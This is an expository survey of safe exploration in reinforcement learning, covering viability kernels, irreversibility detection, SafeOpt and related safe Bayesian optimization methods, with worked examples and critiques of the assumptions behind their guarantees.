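Control theorists work out which states still offer a way to avoid failure. The viability kernel is the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set. Outside the kernel, the agent has either failed already or will fail whatever it does.

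Heim and colleagues explain the idea with a toy spaceship that hovers at one of five heights. Height 5 is the ground, where the ship crashes. Gravity gets stronger near the ground, and the ship can fire its thrusters at either of two strengths or not at all. At heights 1, 2 and 3 it can stay in the air forever, though at height 3 only one action will keep it up, and it can no longer climb to heights 1 and 2. At height 4 it has not yet crashed, but it will, because gravity is stronger than its thrusters. The viability kernel is therefore heights 1 to 3, and the fatal mistake is moving from 3 to 4.

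They turn this into a graded signal by counting how many actions in each state keep the ship in the kernel. The count falls as the ship nears the edge, so a low count is a warning. But the agent has to learn the counts, and the only reliable information comes from crashes, which show that an action was bad. Once every action at some height has led to a crash, that height gets a count of zero, and the agent can then mark down the actions that lead to it. In a continuous version of the game, the researchers deliberately gave the agent a poor first estimate. The agent had nearly learned the true counts after 250 samples, about 20 of which (8 per cent) were failures.

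Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask how much of this the agent needs to know. They assume the designers already have a policy they want to use, called the nominal policy. The agent follows it where its learned constraint allows, and otherwise takes the closest allowed action.

Suppose that at some height the nominal policy sets a thrust of 0.3, but the ship needs at least 0.45 to stay in the kernel. The agent should choose 0.45, the closest safe thrust. It will do so as long as its constraint allows 0.45 and forbids the unsafe thrusts at least as close to 0.3, from 0.15 up to 0.45. A thrust of 0.1 would also be fatal, but the constraint can harmlessly allow it because the agent would never prefer it to 0.45. Massiani and colleagues call the dangerous actions that the agent would otherwise choose the critical set. They prove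 that a constraint that allows the best safe actions leads to the right behaviour throughout the kernel if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

In a test of this on the spaceship, the agent started with a cautious constraint and trained for 20 episodes of at most ten steps, collecting 196 samples. At the end, its constraint underestimated the safe set by 43 per cent. Even so, the thrust it chose differed from the best safe thrust by only 2 per cent of the available range on average, and by 10 per cent at most. When random actions replaced the nominal policy, the agent had to learn nearly the whole safe set, because a random policy may choose any action. After 197 samples it still underestimated the set by 9 per cent.

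This greatly reduces the number of samples needed, but the agent crashed four times, the last time in episode 15. The crashes made up only 2 per cent of the samples but occurred in a fifth of the episodes, and each time the experimenters put the ship back in the air. The agent finds the critical set by following the nominal policy, so it takes critical actions until it has learned to exclude them. The theorem reduces how much the agent has to learn about danger, but the agent still learns some of it by crashing. Massiani and colleagues also point out that the critical set changes with the nominal policy, so an agent that is still improving its policy may have to learn new parts of the boundary.

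Robots that can survive a fall may benefit from starting in positions where failure is unavoidable. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) tested this with a simulated robot, where the kernel is the set of states from which the robot can avoid failing. The robot learned its task in nine trials out of ten when it could also start outside the kernel, compared with three out of ten when it started only from inside. The paper argues for building robots that can "fall with grace", and this result is a good reason to limit the damage from failures where engineers can.

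### Near misses

Drivers learn a lot from near misses. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to simulated cars merging onto a motorway. The cost depends on the distance to the nearest vehicle, and a violation occurs when that distance falls below a safety margin. Collisions are rare in short simulations, but close approaches happen often enough to show whether a change has made the driving safer.

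Suppose an agent driving a car comes too close to another car in one merge out of 50 and collides in one out of 10,000. After 1,000 merges, it will have had about 20 near misses and probably no collisions. It can tell that a new way of merging has halved its near misses long before it can detect any change in collisions. To conclude that collisions have halved too, it must assume that near misses and collisions have the same causes. If most collisions involve a vehicle in the blind spot, the agent could reduce its near misses by following other cars less closely and still crash about as often.

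An agent that does not know what counts as a near miss can learn from the states that preceded its failures. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), the agent learns to recognise "danger states", from which it could reach a catastrophe in a few steps. A separate network estimates the probability of being in such a state, and the agent subtracts a penalty based on this estimate when it evaluates an action. As with MICE, the agent's memory of danger is empty until the first catastrophe.

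Labelling states in this way can also make an agent too cautious. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) compared its method with intrinsic fear, which treats every state within a fixed number of steps before a failure as dangerous. The agent then learns as if those states always led to failure, although a better action might have prevented it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a similar problem with agents that avoid anything resembling a remembered danger. For example, other vehicles are dangerous to a self-driving car, but it could not drive in traffic if it tried to keep away from all of them.

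### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent may be able to recognise a catastrophe without any damage signal, because a catastrophe cannot be undone. A robot that watches a room for long enough will see vases break, but it will never see a broken vase become whole. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) used this asymmetry to train a network whose output rises as time passes, so a sharp rise marks a change that is hard to reverse.

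Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the network can predict the order with confidence, the step from the earlier observation to the later one is probably irreversible. If the agent often moves back and forth between two states, the network can only guess their order.

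They prove a relation between this prediction and what the agent wants to know. Let φ be the probability that the agent returns to state s after taking action a, if it goes on behaving as it does now. Let φ̄ be the probability, according to an ideal version of the network, that s comes after the state that a leads to, when both occur in the same run. Then

$$\bar{\varphi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi(s,a).$$

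If φ̄ is 0.05, the chance of returning is therefore at most 10 per cent. That limit applies only to the agent's present behaviour, and a more skilful agent might be able to get back. For example, in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to undo. An agent moving at random would almost never undo it. In their experiments, however, the network's estimates for Sokoban closely matched the truth.

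Two methods use a trained network to judge whether an action can be reversed. The first penalises the agent for steps that look irreversible. The second rejects such actions and draws again until it finds one that looks reversible enough. A test of the second method used a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The network was trained on runs by a random policy, which dropped the pole after about 20 steps on average. A policy that still chose at random, but only among the actions the network accepted, then balanced the pole for up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

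Another test comes closer to safe exploration. The agent has to reach a goal and can either take a stone path or cross grass, which turns brown when stepped on. With the rejection method, the agent learned to reach the goal more slowly but spoiled no grass during training. But the researchers had first trained the network on runs of a random policy. The network could learn that grass turns brown only from runs in which the policy had stepped on it, so the agent's safe training depended on harm the random policy had already done.

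The network can predict the order only of events that occur in its data, and the formal definition applies only to pairs of states that appear in the same run. If no vase has ever broken, the network can judge the risk only from the vase's resemblance to other things that broke. It may also mistake an agent's habits for limits on what is possible. For example, if an agent always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network may conclude that nobody can go back to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues try to prevent this by using agents whose behaviour keeps changing and is partly random, but such behaviour is undesirable around fragile objects like vases.

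*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using one threshold for every situation and for comparing only events that are close together in time, which misses actions that take a long time to undo. Its alternative measures how often the agent returns to a state within a chosen number of steps. It also adds a way to roll back bad steps, which is easy in a simulator but not possible for a rover that has driven into a crater.

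Irreversibility is also different from harm. Pushing a box onto its target in Sokoban may be irreversible and correct, while a robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour creates a danger it can reverse by moving away. An agent that avoids irreversible actions will therefore refuse some good actions and allow some bad ones. But unlike an agent with a damage sensor, it doesn't need to be told in advance what damage looks like.

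### Harm that gives no warning

All these methods depend on safe experience containing some sign of danger, and some dangers give very little. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes crash constraints, where a successful trial gives the robot measurements but a crash tells it only that the trial failed. Engineers often assign a fixed penalty to every crash or use whatever data the robot collected beforehand.

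*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a real four-legged robot learning to jump. Higher jumps need more electric current. If the motors together draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut everything down, and the robot lands badly. The robot could measure its current on every successful jump, so it had a graded signal, but neither it nor the researchers knew the limit. A reading of 104 amperes could therefore have been far below the limit or just under it.

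Their method therefore learned the limit as well. Each successful jump shows that the limit is higher than the current it used. Each failure shows that the current, which nobody could measure, was above the limit. The search took 50 jumps, with ten reported failures. The best jump reached 78 centimetres, about 13 centimetres higher than the best result of earlier manual tuning, and used about 104 amperes. The method estimated the limit at 112 amperes. Without the failures, the data would have shown only that the limit was above the highest current measured in a successful jump. The researchers mention that someone with the expertise could instead have estimated the limit from the motor manufacturer's data.

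In that case, the robot could measure the quantity being limited and stay well below the limit. Danger can also begin abruptly, without any measurement showing that it is near. Heim and colleagues had this problem with a simulated running robot. Along most of the safety boundary, the number of safe actions shrank gradually, and the agent found the boundary with few failures or none. Along one part, the number dropped suddenly, and the agent had to fail many times to find the boundary there.

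A hidden trigger is even harder to learn about safely. Suppose that a building has 100 doors that look alike, and exactly one of them sets off an explosion. Opening a safe door shows only that the trap is behind one of the others. The agent's safe set therefore contains only the doors it has already opened, and it cannot try a new one without risking the explosion. After it has opened 90 doors without harm, the chance that the next one explodes has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

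## Expanding outward from a known safe start

Most methods of safe exploration assume that similar actions have similar effects. For example, climbing a slope of 20 degrees is nearly as safe as climbing one of 19. An agent that can rely on this may start from a safe seed, a set of states or actions already known to be safe, and work outward in small steps, measuring the danger as it goes.

The agent also needs to know how quickly the safety margin can change with distance. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on that rate. Let g(x) be the safety margin at x, which must never fall below a threshold h, and let d(x, x′) be the distance from x to another point x′. The margin at x′ is then at least g(x) − L·d(x, x′). If this value is at least h, the agent can conclude that x′ is safe without visiting it.

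### Halving the gap

Suppose a robot moves along a line where the safety margin is g(x) = 3 − x. Harm occurs where the margin is below zero, which is beyond x = 3. The robot doesn't know g, but it knows that position 0 is safe and can measure the margin wherever it stands. Its designers have set L = 2.

At position 0 the robot measures a margin of 3. Even if the margin falls as fast as L allows, by 2 per unit of distance, it will not reach zero before position 1.5. The robot can therefore move to 1.5 and measure again.

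| Position | Measured margin | Distance it can safely move | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.625 |
| 2.625 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 2.8125 |

Each move halves the gap between the robot and the danger, so the robot never crosses the edge. After ten moves the gap is about 0.003, and the robot has located the danger almost exactly without a single example of harm. It only needed to know that the margin never falls faster than 2 per unit, not that the margin follows a straight line.

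The designers were cautious in choosing L = 2, since the true rate of change in this example is 1. With L = 1, the robot would have reached the edge in one move. With L = 10, each move would cover only a tenth of the remaining gap, and the robot would need 66 moves to get as close as it does in ten with L = 2. An L below the true rate would send it over the edge.

### SafeOpt

Real measurements are noisy, so the agent never knows the margin exactly. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, addressed this with an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent chooses from a finite list of settings, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. Each setting x has an unknown average result f(x). The agent looks for the setting with the highest f(x) but must never choose one with f(x) below h.

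In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for every setting. To do this, it fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This is a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting, including those the agent has not tried. The interval is μ ± √β·σ, where β controls how cautious the agent is. The agent also keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so an interval can shrink but never grow.

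2. It takes the bottom of each interval as a lower bound, l(x), and the top as an upper bound, u(x).

3. It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x that is already in the set satisfies

$$l(x)-L\,d(x,x')\;\ge\;h .$$

4. It finds the expanders. These are safe settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set. If the result at x turned out to be as good as the upper bound, the safe set would grow.

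5. It also finds the safe settings that might be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the safe set. From these and the expanders, it tries the setting with the widest interval.

Suppose the robot on the line, with L = 2 and h = 0, has an interval of 2.8 to 3.2 for the margin at position 0 and 1.1 to 1.9 for the margin at 1.5. The lower bound at 1.5 shows that the robot is safe as far as 2.05. If the margin there were 1.9, it would be safe as far as 2.45, so position 1.5 is an expander. Position 0 is not an expander, because another measurement there could show safety only as far as 1.6, which is already known to be safe. The robot uses the upper bounds to decide where measuring is worthwhile, but it goes only where the lower bounds show it is safe.

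Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the agent tries is safe. After enough rounds, the agent also finds a setting whose result is within ε of the best it can safely reach. The number of rounds grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so halving ε takes at least four times as many rounds. The theorem assumes a safe seed, a known L, bounded noise and a known limit on how complicated f can be, which the agent needs to choose β.

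The expanders are necessary because an agent that looks only for good results can get stuck. In a test on 100 random functions, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tried the most promising safe setting. The simpler method sometimes skipped poor settings just above the threshold, although measuring them would have let it reach better ones.

Another test used film ratings and counted a below-average rating as harm. For one customer, whose seed was *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. An algorithm without a safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, and it scored below the threshold. A third test used data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, for which bad stimulation patterns are often painful. In both the film and rat tests, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices. But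 in the film test, other customers' ratings determined which films counted as similar, so those customers had already watched the bad films.

SafeOpt also takes measurements that a patient might not want. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, even those the agent already knows to be worse. The paper proposes a method that expands the set only towards settings that might be best.

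Some versions of SafeOpt do not use the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly results can change between settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt this way to tune the flight controls of small drones. These versions treat a setting as safe if its confidence interval lies entirely above the safety threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that they are popular. They still assume that danger changes gradually, because the Gaussian process can estimate the result of an untried setting only by assuming that it is similar to the results of nearby settings.

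### Safe ground that the agent never finds

Suppose the ground on the robot's line becomes safe again at x = 5. The margin is now |x − 4| − 1, which falls from 3 at position 0 to −1 at position 4 and then rises again. The robot behaves as before and stops just short of 3. To know that position 5 is safe, it would need a margin of at least 2 × (5 − x) at some position x that it can reach. The required margin is 10 at position 0, where the actual margin is 3, and about 4 near position 3, where the actual margin is almost zero.

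A measurement at x shows that everything within a distance of g(x)/L is safe. If L is correct, this area contains no dangerous points, so it always ends before the danger begins. The robot therefore can't learn about ground on the far side of the danger unless it can find a way around, however good its measurements are. There is no way around on a line, or on a map where the danger forms a complete ring.

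SafeOpt's agent can choose any setting at any time, so it could choose one on the far side of an unsafe region without passing through the region. It doesn't do so because it never has enough evidence that the setting is safe.

Noise shrinks the reachable area further. If the agent can learn the margin only to within ε, it can rely only on g(x) − ε, so with ε = 0.1 the robot on the original line stops at 2.9. It also can't pass through a safe corridor where the margin is always below 0.1. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the seed at a given accuracy, rather than the best safe setting overall.

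The difference can be large. If the best position on the robot's line is 6, the robot loses the same amount in every round and never detects the loss, as with Sridharan and Yoo's non-expandable sets. It can avoid this only if someone supplies a second seed on the far side.

### Getting back

A rover has to travel to a place before it can measure anything there. Each place along the way must be safe, and the rover must also be able to leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a skier who avoids skiing into a valley that has no lift. The slope and the valley floor may be safe, but the skier can't get back up.

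An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other. Ergodicity formalizes the common assumption that every mistake is recoverable. This assumption fails in environments with what *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls "fatal states", which the agent can never leave.

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level p if an agent following it, when recalled at a random moment, can get home with probability at least p. In their simulation, a rover explored a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. It started with a rough height map made from orbit and a measure of the map's errors. They recorded how much of its uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

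| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed (reduction in entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, the rover learned more when allowed to take more risk, and with a safety requirement of 100 per cent it could not explore at all. A 30 per cent chance of losing the rover is a large risk to take for the extra knowledge.

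An agent that knows a way back exists may still not know which path it is. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case, like the Heaven-or-Hell problem, where either of two paths is equally likely to be the way back and the agent can only guess. They therefore require a single return policy that succeeds with a set probability, given what the agent knows now. Finding out whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly, so the agent sometimes refuses safe trips.

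Turchetta and colleagues combined the return journey with SafeOpt in an algorithm called SafeMDP. The agent may enter a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

- The lower bound and L show that it is safe, as in SafeOpt.
- The agent can reach it in one move from the states that it already accepts.
- A path leads from it back to those states, and every state on the path meets the first condition.

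The simulated rover needed all three conditions. A version that ignored the return condition never tried to climb a slope that was too steep, but it quickly reached a place where it had no safe move left. The full algorithm explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version with all three conditions that ignored the expanders was just as safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

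This result supports the method more than the theorem behind it. The theorem requires L to identify safe states and a β that grows over time so that the guarantee covers the whole run. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues judged safety from the Gaussian process alone and fixed β at 2, which aims for safety at each measurement rather than across all 525. They left some margin for error by setting the limit at 25 degrees instead of the rover's 30.

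Requiring a return can also rule out places where the agent would be safe forever. The toy spaceship from the previous section can stay in the air indefinitely at height 3, but it can't climb from there back to heights 1 and 2. So an agent that starts with heights 1 and 2 as its seed would never go to height 3. This restriction makes sense if a person may want the ship back, but it isn't needed to avoid a crash.

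*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the same conditions to systems that move continuously rather than from square to square. Its agent saves time by measuring only near the boundary of the safe set, where new information can expand the set.

### Cheaper calculations for a rover

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm Murali and colleagues published in 2026, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ. Each new measurement changes only the nearby averages, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover has.

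Using measurements from nearby points introduces an error that more data cannot remove. A measurement taken at a distance λ may differ from the true value by as much as Lλ, so the confidence interval always extends at least that far on each side. The rest of the interval comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate.

The algorithm first has the rover expand the safe set using the same three conditions as SafeMDP, then look for rewards inside it. Murali and colleagues assume a safe seed, a known L and full knowledge of where each move leads, but not the limit on complexity that SafeOpt requires.

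On the Martian map, they compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes.

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States identified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time for safe exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |

CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP, but the figure of 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe squares, because the 40 by 40 map has only 1,600. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison also stops expanding its safe set early, once its best policy no longer seems to need more ground. Some of the difference therefore comes from this early stopping and not from a failure to find safe ground.

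The difference in computing time is more convincing because it follows from how the two methods work. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more iterations, so the rover saves computing time but has to drive further. This is worthwhile only if the extra driving matters less than the computing time saved.

Their guarantee about rewards is also weak at these settings. The final policy's total reward is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best that is safely possible, where β̄ is an accuracy that must be greater than Lλ. With L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is more than 16, while the highest possible total is 100 if the reward is at most 1 per step.

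### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

The methods of Turchetta, Murali and their colleagues assume that the agent knows where each move leads and has to learn which places are dangerous. A robot on ice has the opposite problem, because it can see the edge of the road but doesn't know how far it will slide. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study this case in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*.

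Their agent keeps a list of the next states it still considers possible for each state and action. It uses these lists to work out a feasible zone, a set of states and actions in which it can stay without ever breaking the constraint, whichever possibilities turn out to be true. It then explores the whole zone and learns the true result of each action there. Next it uses L to shorten the lists outside the zone. If an action just inside the zone moved the robot by one metre, a nearly identical action just outside cannot move it by ten. Shorter lists lead to a larger zone, and the agent repeats the process until neither the lists nor the zone changes. Yang and colleagues call this point the equilibrium and regard reaching it as the goal of safe exploration.

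They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Once the agent's zone is the largest that its lists allow, the agent can expand it only by shortening the list for at least one action outside it. The agent's data all come from inside the zone, so it can use them to shorten that list only if what happens inside is connected in some way to what happens outside, for instance by L.

In three simulated tasks, the agent never broke the constraint. It found all of the true feasible zone when pushing a point along a line, 96 per cent when steering a unicycle around an obstacle, and 52 per cent when swinging a pendulum. Yang and colleagues say that, for the pendulum, the rest of the zone may be impossible to reach safely, or their algorithm may have missed some of it because it uses a shortcut to avoid another NP-hard calculation.

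In the first task, the seed was exact knowledge of how the point moved in a small area around its resting position. When that area had a radius of 2, the agent eventually found the whole zone. With a radius of 1 it found 0.44 per cent of the zone, and with no seed it found 0.04 per cent. If the seed is too small, the agent may therefore find almost none of the zone, even when all the other assumptions are true.

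The guarantee requires that every list include the true result at the start and that L be no lower than the true rate. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues met the first condition by building the lists around the true dynamics. For a real robot, they suggest starting from the laws of physics with a range of values for quantities such as mass and friction, or from data collected earlier. The agent can't normally reach a separate part of the feasible zone unless somebody starts it there.

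### Larger problems

Keeping a list for every state and action is impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply the idea of a safe seed to whole policies. Their agent starts with a few policies whose expected cost is within a budget d, and learns a model of the dynamics as it runs them. It treats a new policy as safe if

$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;d .$$

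Here π′ is a policy the agent already accepts, P(π′) is its expected cost under the worst dynamics that still fit the data, and D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much more the new policy π could cost than π′. The rule is SafeOpt's, with policies in place of settings. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume a safe seed, a known cost function, Lipschitz constants for the cost and the dynamics, and a limit on how complicated the dynamics are.

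The rule relies on a harm budget, d. If d is zero, the agent can never add a policy that acts differently, because any such policy has a distance D above zero.

Even a generous cost budget allows only tiny policy changes. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the budget is 25, the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. Starting from a policy with zero cost, the agent can accept only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by about 0.00025 on average, because a small change in one action may lead to a different state, which could affect the cost of every later step.

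For their experiments, As and colleagues used a more practical rule. The agent accepts a policy if its expected cost is within the budget under all the dynamics that fit the data so far. With Gaussian processes, it incurred no cost while learning about a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. A version that relied only on its best estimate of the dynamics did incur costs. The cautious agent was safer but ended with a lower reward.

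As and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that see through a camera. This version uses neural networks, so the theorem does not apply to it. They say it is impractical to keep an agent safe when its network begins with random weights and it has no other knowledge, so they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it broke the constraint much less than the comparison methods did, but still broke it sometimes. They say the warm-up stands in for data that a real robot would collect under supervision. For a real robot, the harm done during that period would depend entirely on the supervisor.

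## Where the smoothness assumption comes from

The robot on the line avoided harm because its designers set L = 2, while its true margin, 3 − x, falls by only 1 per unit of distance.

Suppose L were 0.5. At position 0 the robot measures a margin of 3 and calculates that the margin can't reach zero before position 6. It moves to position 6, where the true margin is −3, so it does harm on its first move while following its rule exactly. The same happens for any L below 1; even L = 0.9 sends the robot to 3.33, where the margin is already negative. An L that is too high, such as 10, keeps the robot safe but slows it down.

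### Learning the constant from safe measurements

The robot could try to learn L itself. It takes readings at positions 0 and 0.5, sees the margin fall from 3 to 2.5, and concludes that L = 1, which happens to be right on this line.

Now suppose the ground gets steeper at position 2, and from there the margin falls by 5 per unit and reaches zero at 2.2. The readings at 0 and 0.5 are the same as before, so the robot again concludes that L = 1. It moves to position 3, where the margin is −4. It had to measure beyond position 2 to discover the steep part, but it needs L to decide whether it can safely go there. The designers' L = 2 also fails, because the robot moves to 1.5 and then to 2.25, just past the edge.

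Exact measurements can show that L is at least the steepest change measured so far, but they can't rule out a higher value. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects methods that estimate L from data wherever harm must never occur, because the measurements for the estimate must already be safe, which is the same circularity as in the original problem. Murali and colleagues argue that L is more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternatives, but their algorithm takes it as known.

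### A second constant

SafeOpt also needs a constant that is harder to choose than L. Its confidence intervals are μ ± β·σ, and a valid β has the form

$$\beta_t = B + N_t .$$

N_t is an allowance for noise. B is an upper limit on the unknown function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures how rough the function is by the standards of the Gaussian process. A function with many sharp bumps has a higher norm than a gently rolling one.

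Mathematicians understand the norm well and can write it in several ways, for instance as a kind of energy that gives rapid oscillations the most weight. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* examines these formulas and finds no way to derive a value for B from what an engineer realistically knows about a machine.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that measurements don't supply B either. Many functions pass through any set of exact measurements, and the algorithm can compute the one with the lowest norm. The true function also passes through them, so its norm is at least that high, but it may be far higher if the function changes sharply where nobody has measured.

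Engineers therefore usually skip the calculation and set β to 2, 3 or 4. In 2024 the researchers knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did otherwise. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), the practice continues and leaves the guarantees with little practical meaning.

### What a wrong constant does

To test the shortcut, the researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. From each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, built intervals with β = 2, and checked whether the function stayed inside them everywhere. On average, a function left the intervals somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

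The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average. If every function had broken out either always or never, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450, so the results were close to all-or-nothing. A team that has used β = 2 on one robot without trouble has therefore learned little about whether that value will work on the next.

These figures overstate the danger. The researchers took measurements from only a quarter of the range they checked, so many of the breaks may have been far from any data. A broken interval also does harm only if it leads SafeOpt to try something unsafe. The researchers therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, asking for a risk of at most 1 per cent wherever they set a norm.

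| Setting (true norm 10) | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm set to 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (no norm needed) | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

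Final performance is how far the run got from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function. With the norm set too low, the average violation rate was 0.86 per cent, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs broke the constraint. The low average is not enough for someone with a real robot, who has only one function and doesn't know whether it is the worst one.

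With the correct norm there were no violations, but three runs in ten never started because the intervals were too wide. Doubling the norm stopped two thirds of the runs. Setting L too high can also stall a search. In an experiment in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), an overestimated L kept the safe region from reaching the constraint boundary.

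An engineer whose search is stuck will be tempted to lower the constant until the search moves again. Engineers normally tune most settings of a learning algorithm this way, but here each trial of a lower value may do harm. The researchers conclude that a problem with a hard safety requirement allows no tuning phase.

### Doing without the norm

Their own solution is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It keeps the constant L and replaces the norm with a limit E on how far any measurement can be from the truth. If the agent has measured y at a safe setting x, it accepts a new setting x′ when

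$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; h .$$

Suppose the robot on the line has L = 2 and E = 0.1 and gets a reading of 2.95 at position 0. The true margin is at least 2.85, so the robot can safely move as far as 1.425. If L and E are right, harm is impossible, whereas SafeOpt guarantees only that harm is improbable. The robot still uses the Gaussian process to choose where to measure within the safe set, so a bad β can waste time but can't cause a violation.

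LoSBO had no violations in the test and the best final performance. But the researchers obtained L by calculating the steepest slope of the true function over its whole range, including the unsafe parts, and adding 10 per cent. This is a fair way to compare algorithms that take L as given, but nobody can do it for a real robot. The researchers also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and suspect that in some unusual cases it would not. The noise limit E is also an assumption, and no E would be valid for noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which has no upper limit.

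*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering of a real Opel Astra on a closed track. The car had to stay within two metres of its planned path. It also had to avoid swinging too sharply after a simulated one-metre disturbance.

The first experiment tuned one setting over 15 trials, and the second tuned three settings over 13. Neither broke a constraint. The best steering was 70 per cent better than the starting point in the first and 28 per cent better in the second.

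The values of L came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the path constraint in the first experiment, L was 4, with the steering setting scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ignoring noise, this implied that if the car strayed by one metre during a lap, every setting within a quarter of the full range from the one used would keep it on the track.

Twenty-eight trials without a violation do not show that these constants were right, because a value that is too low causes harm only if the search happens to try an unsafe setting. For the swinging constraint, L was 3 in simulation but 1.5 on the car, which is less cautious. Faults in the communication protocol also gave the algorithm some false measurements. Menn and colleagues take the result as evidence that the method is robust to them, but a false measurement can be off by more than E, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

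### Estimating the norm during the search

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm and tries to learn a safe over-estimate of it. A neural network first predicts the norm from the measurements so far. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit those measurements and computes their norms. It accepts the prediction if it is above the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. If the prediction keeps failing this test, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor chosen by the user.

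In one test, the true norm was 2, and both methods began by assuming a much smoother function. SafeOpt could not correct this assumption and made unsafe choices, while PACSBO raised its estimate of the norm and stayed safe.

Their theorem assumes that the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true norm. The researchers note that this can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random functions are too smooth. They left a proof of safety to later work.

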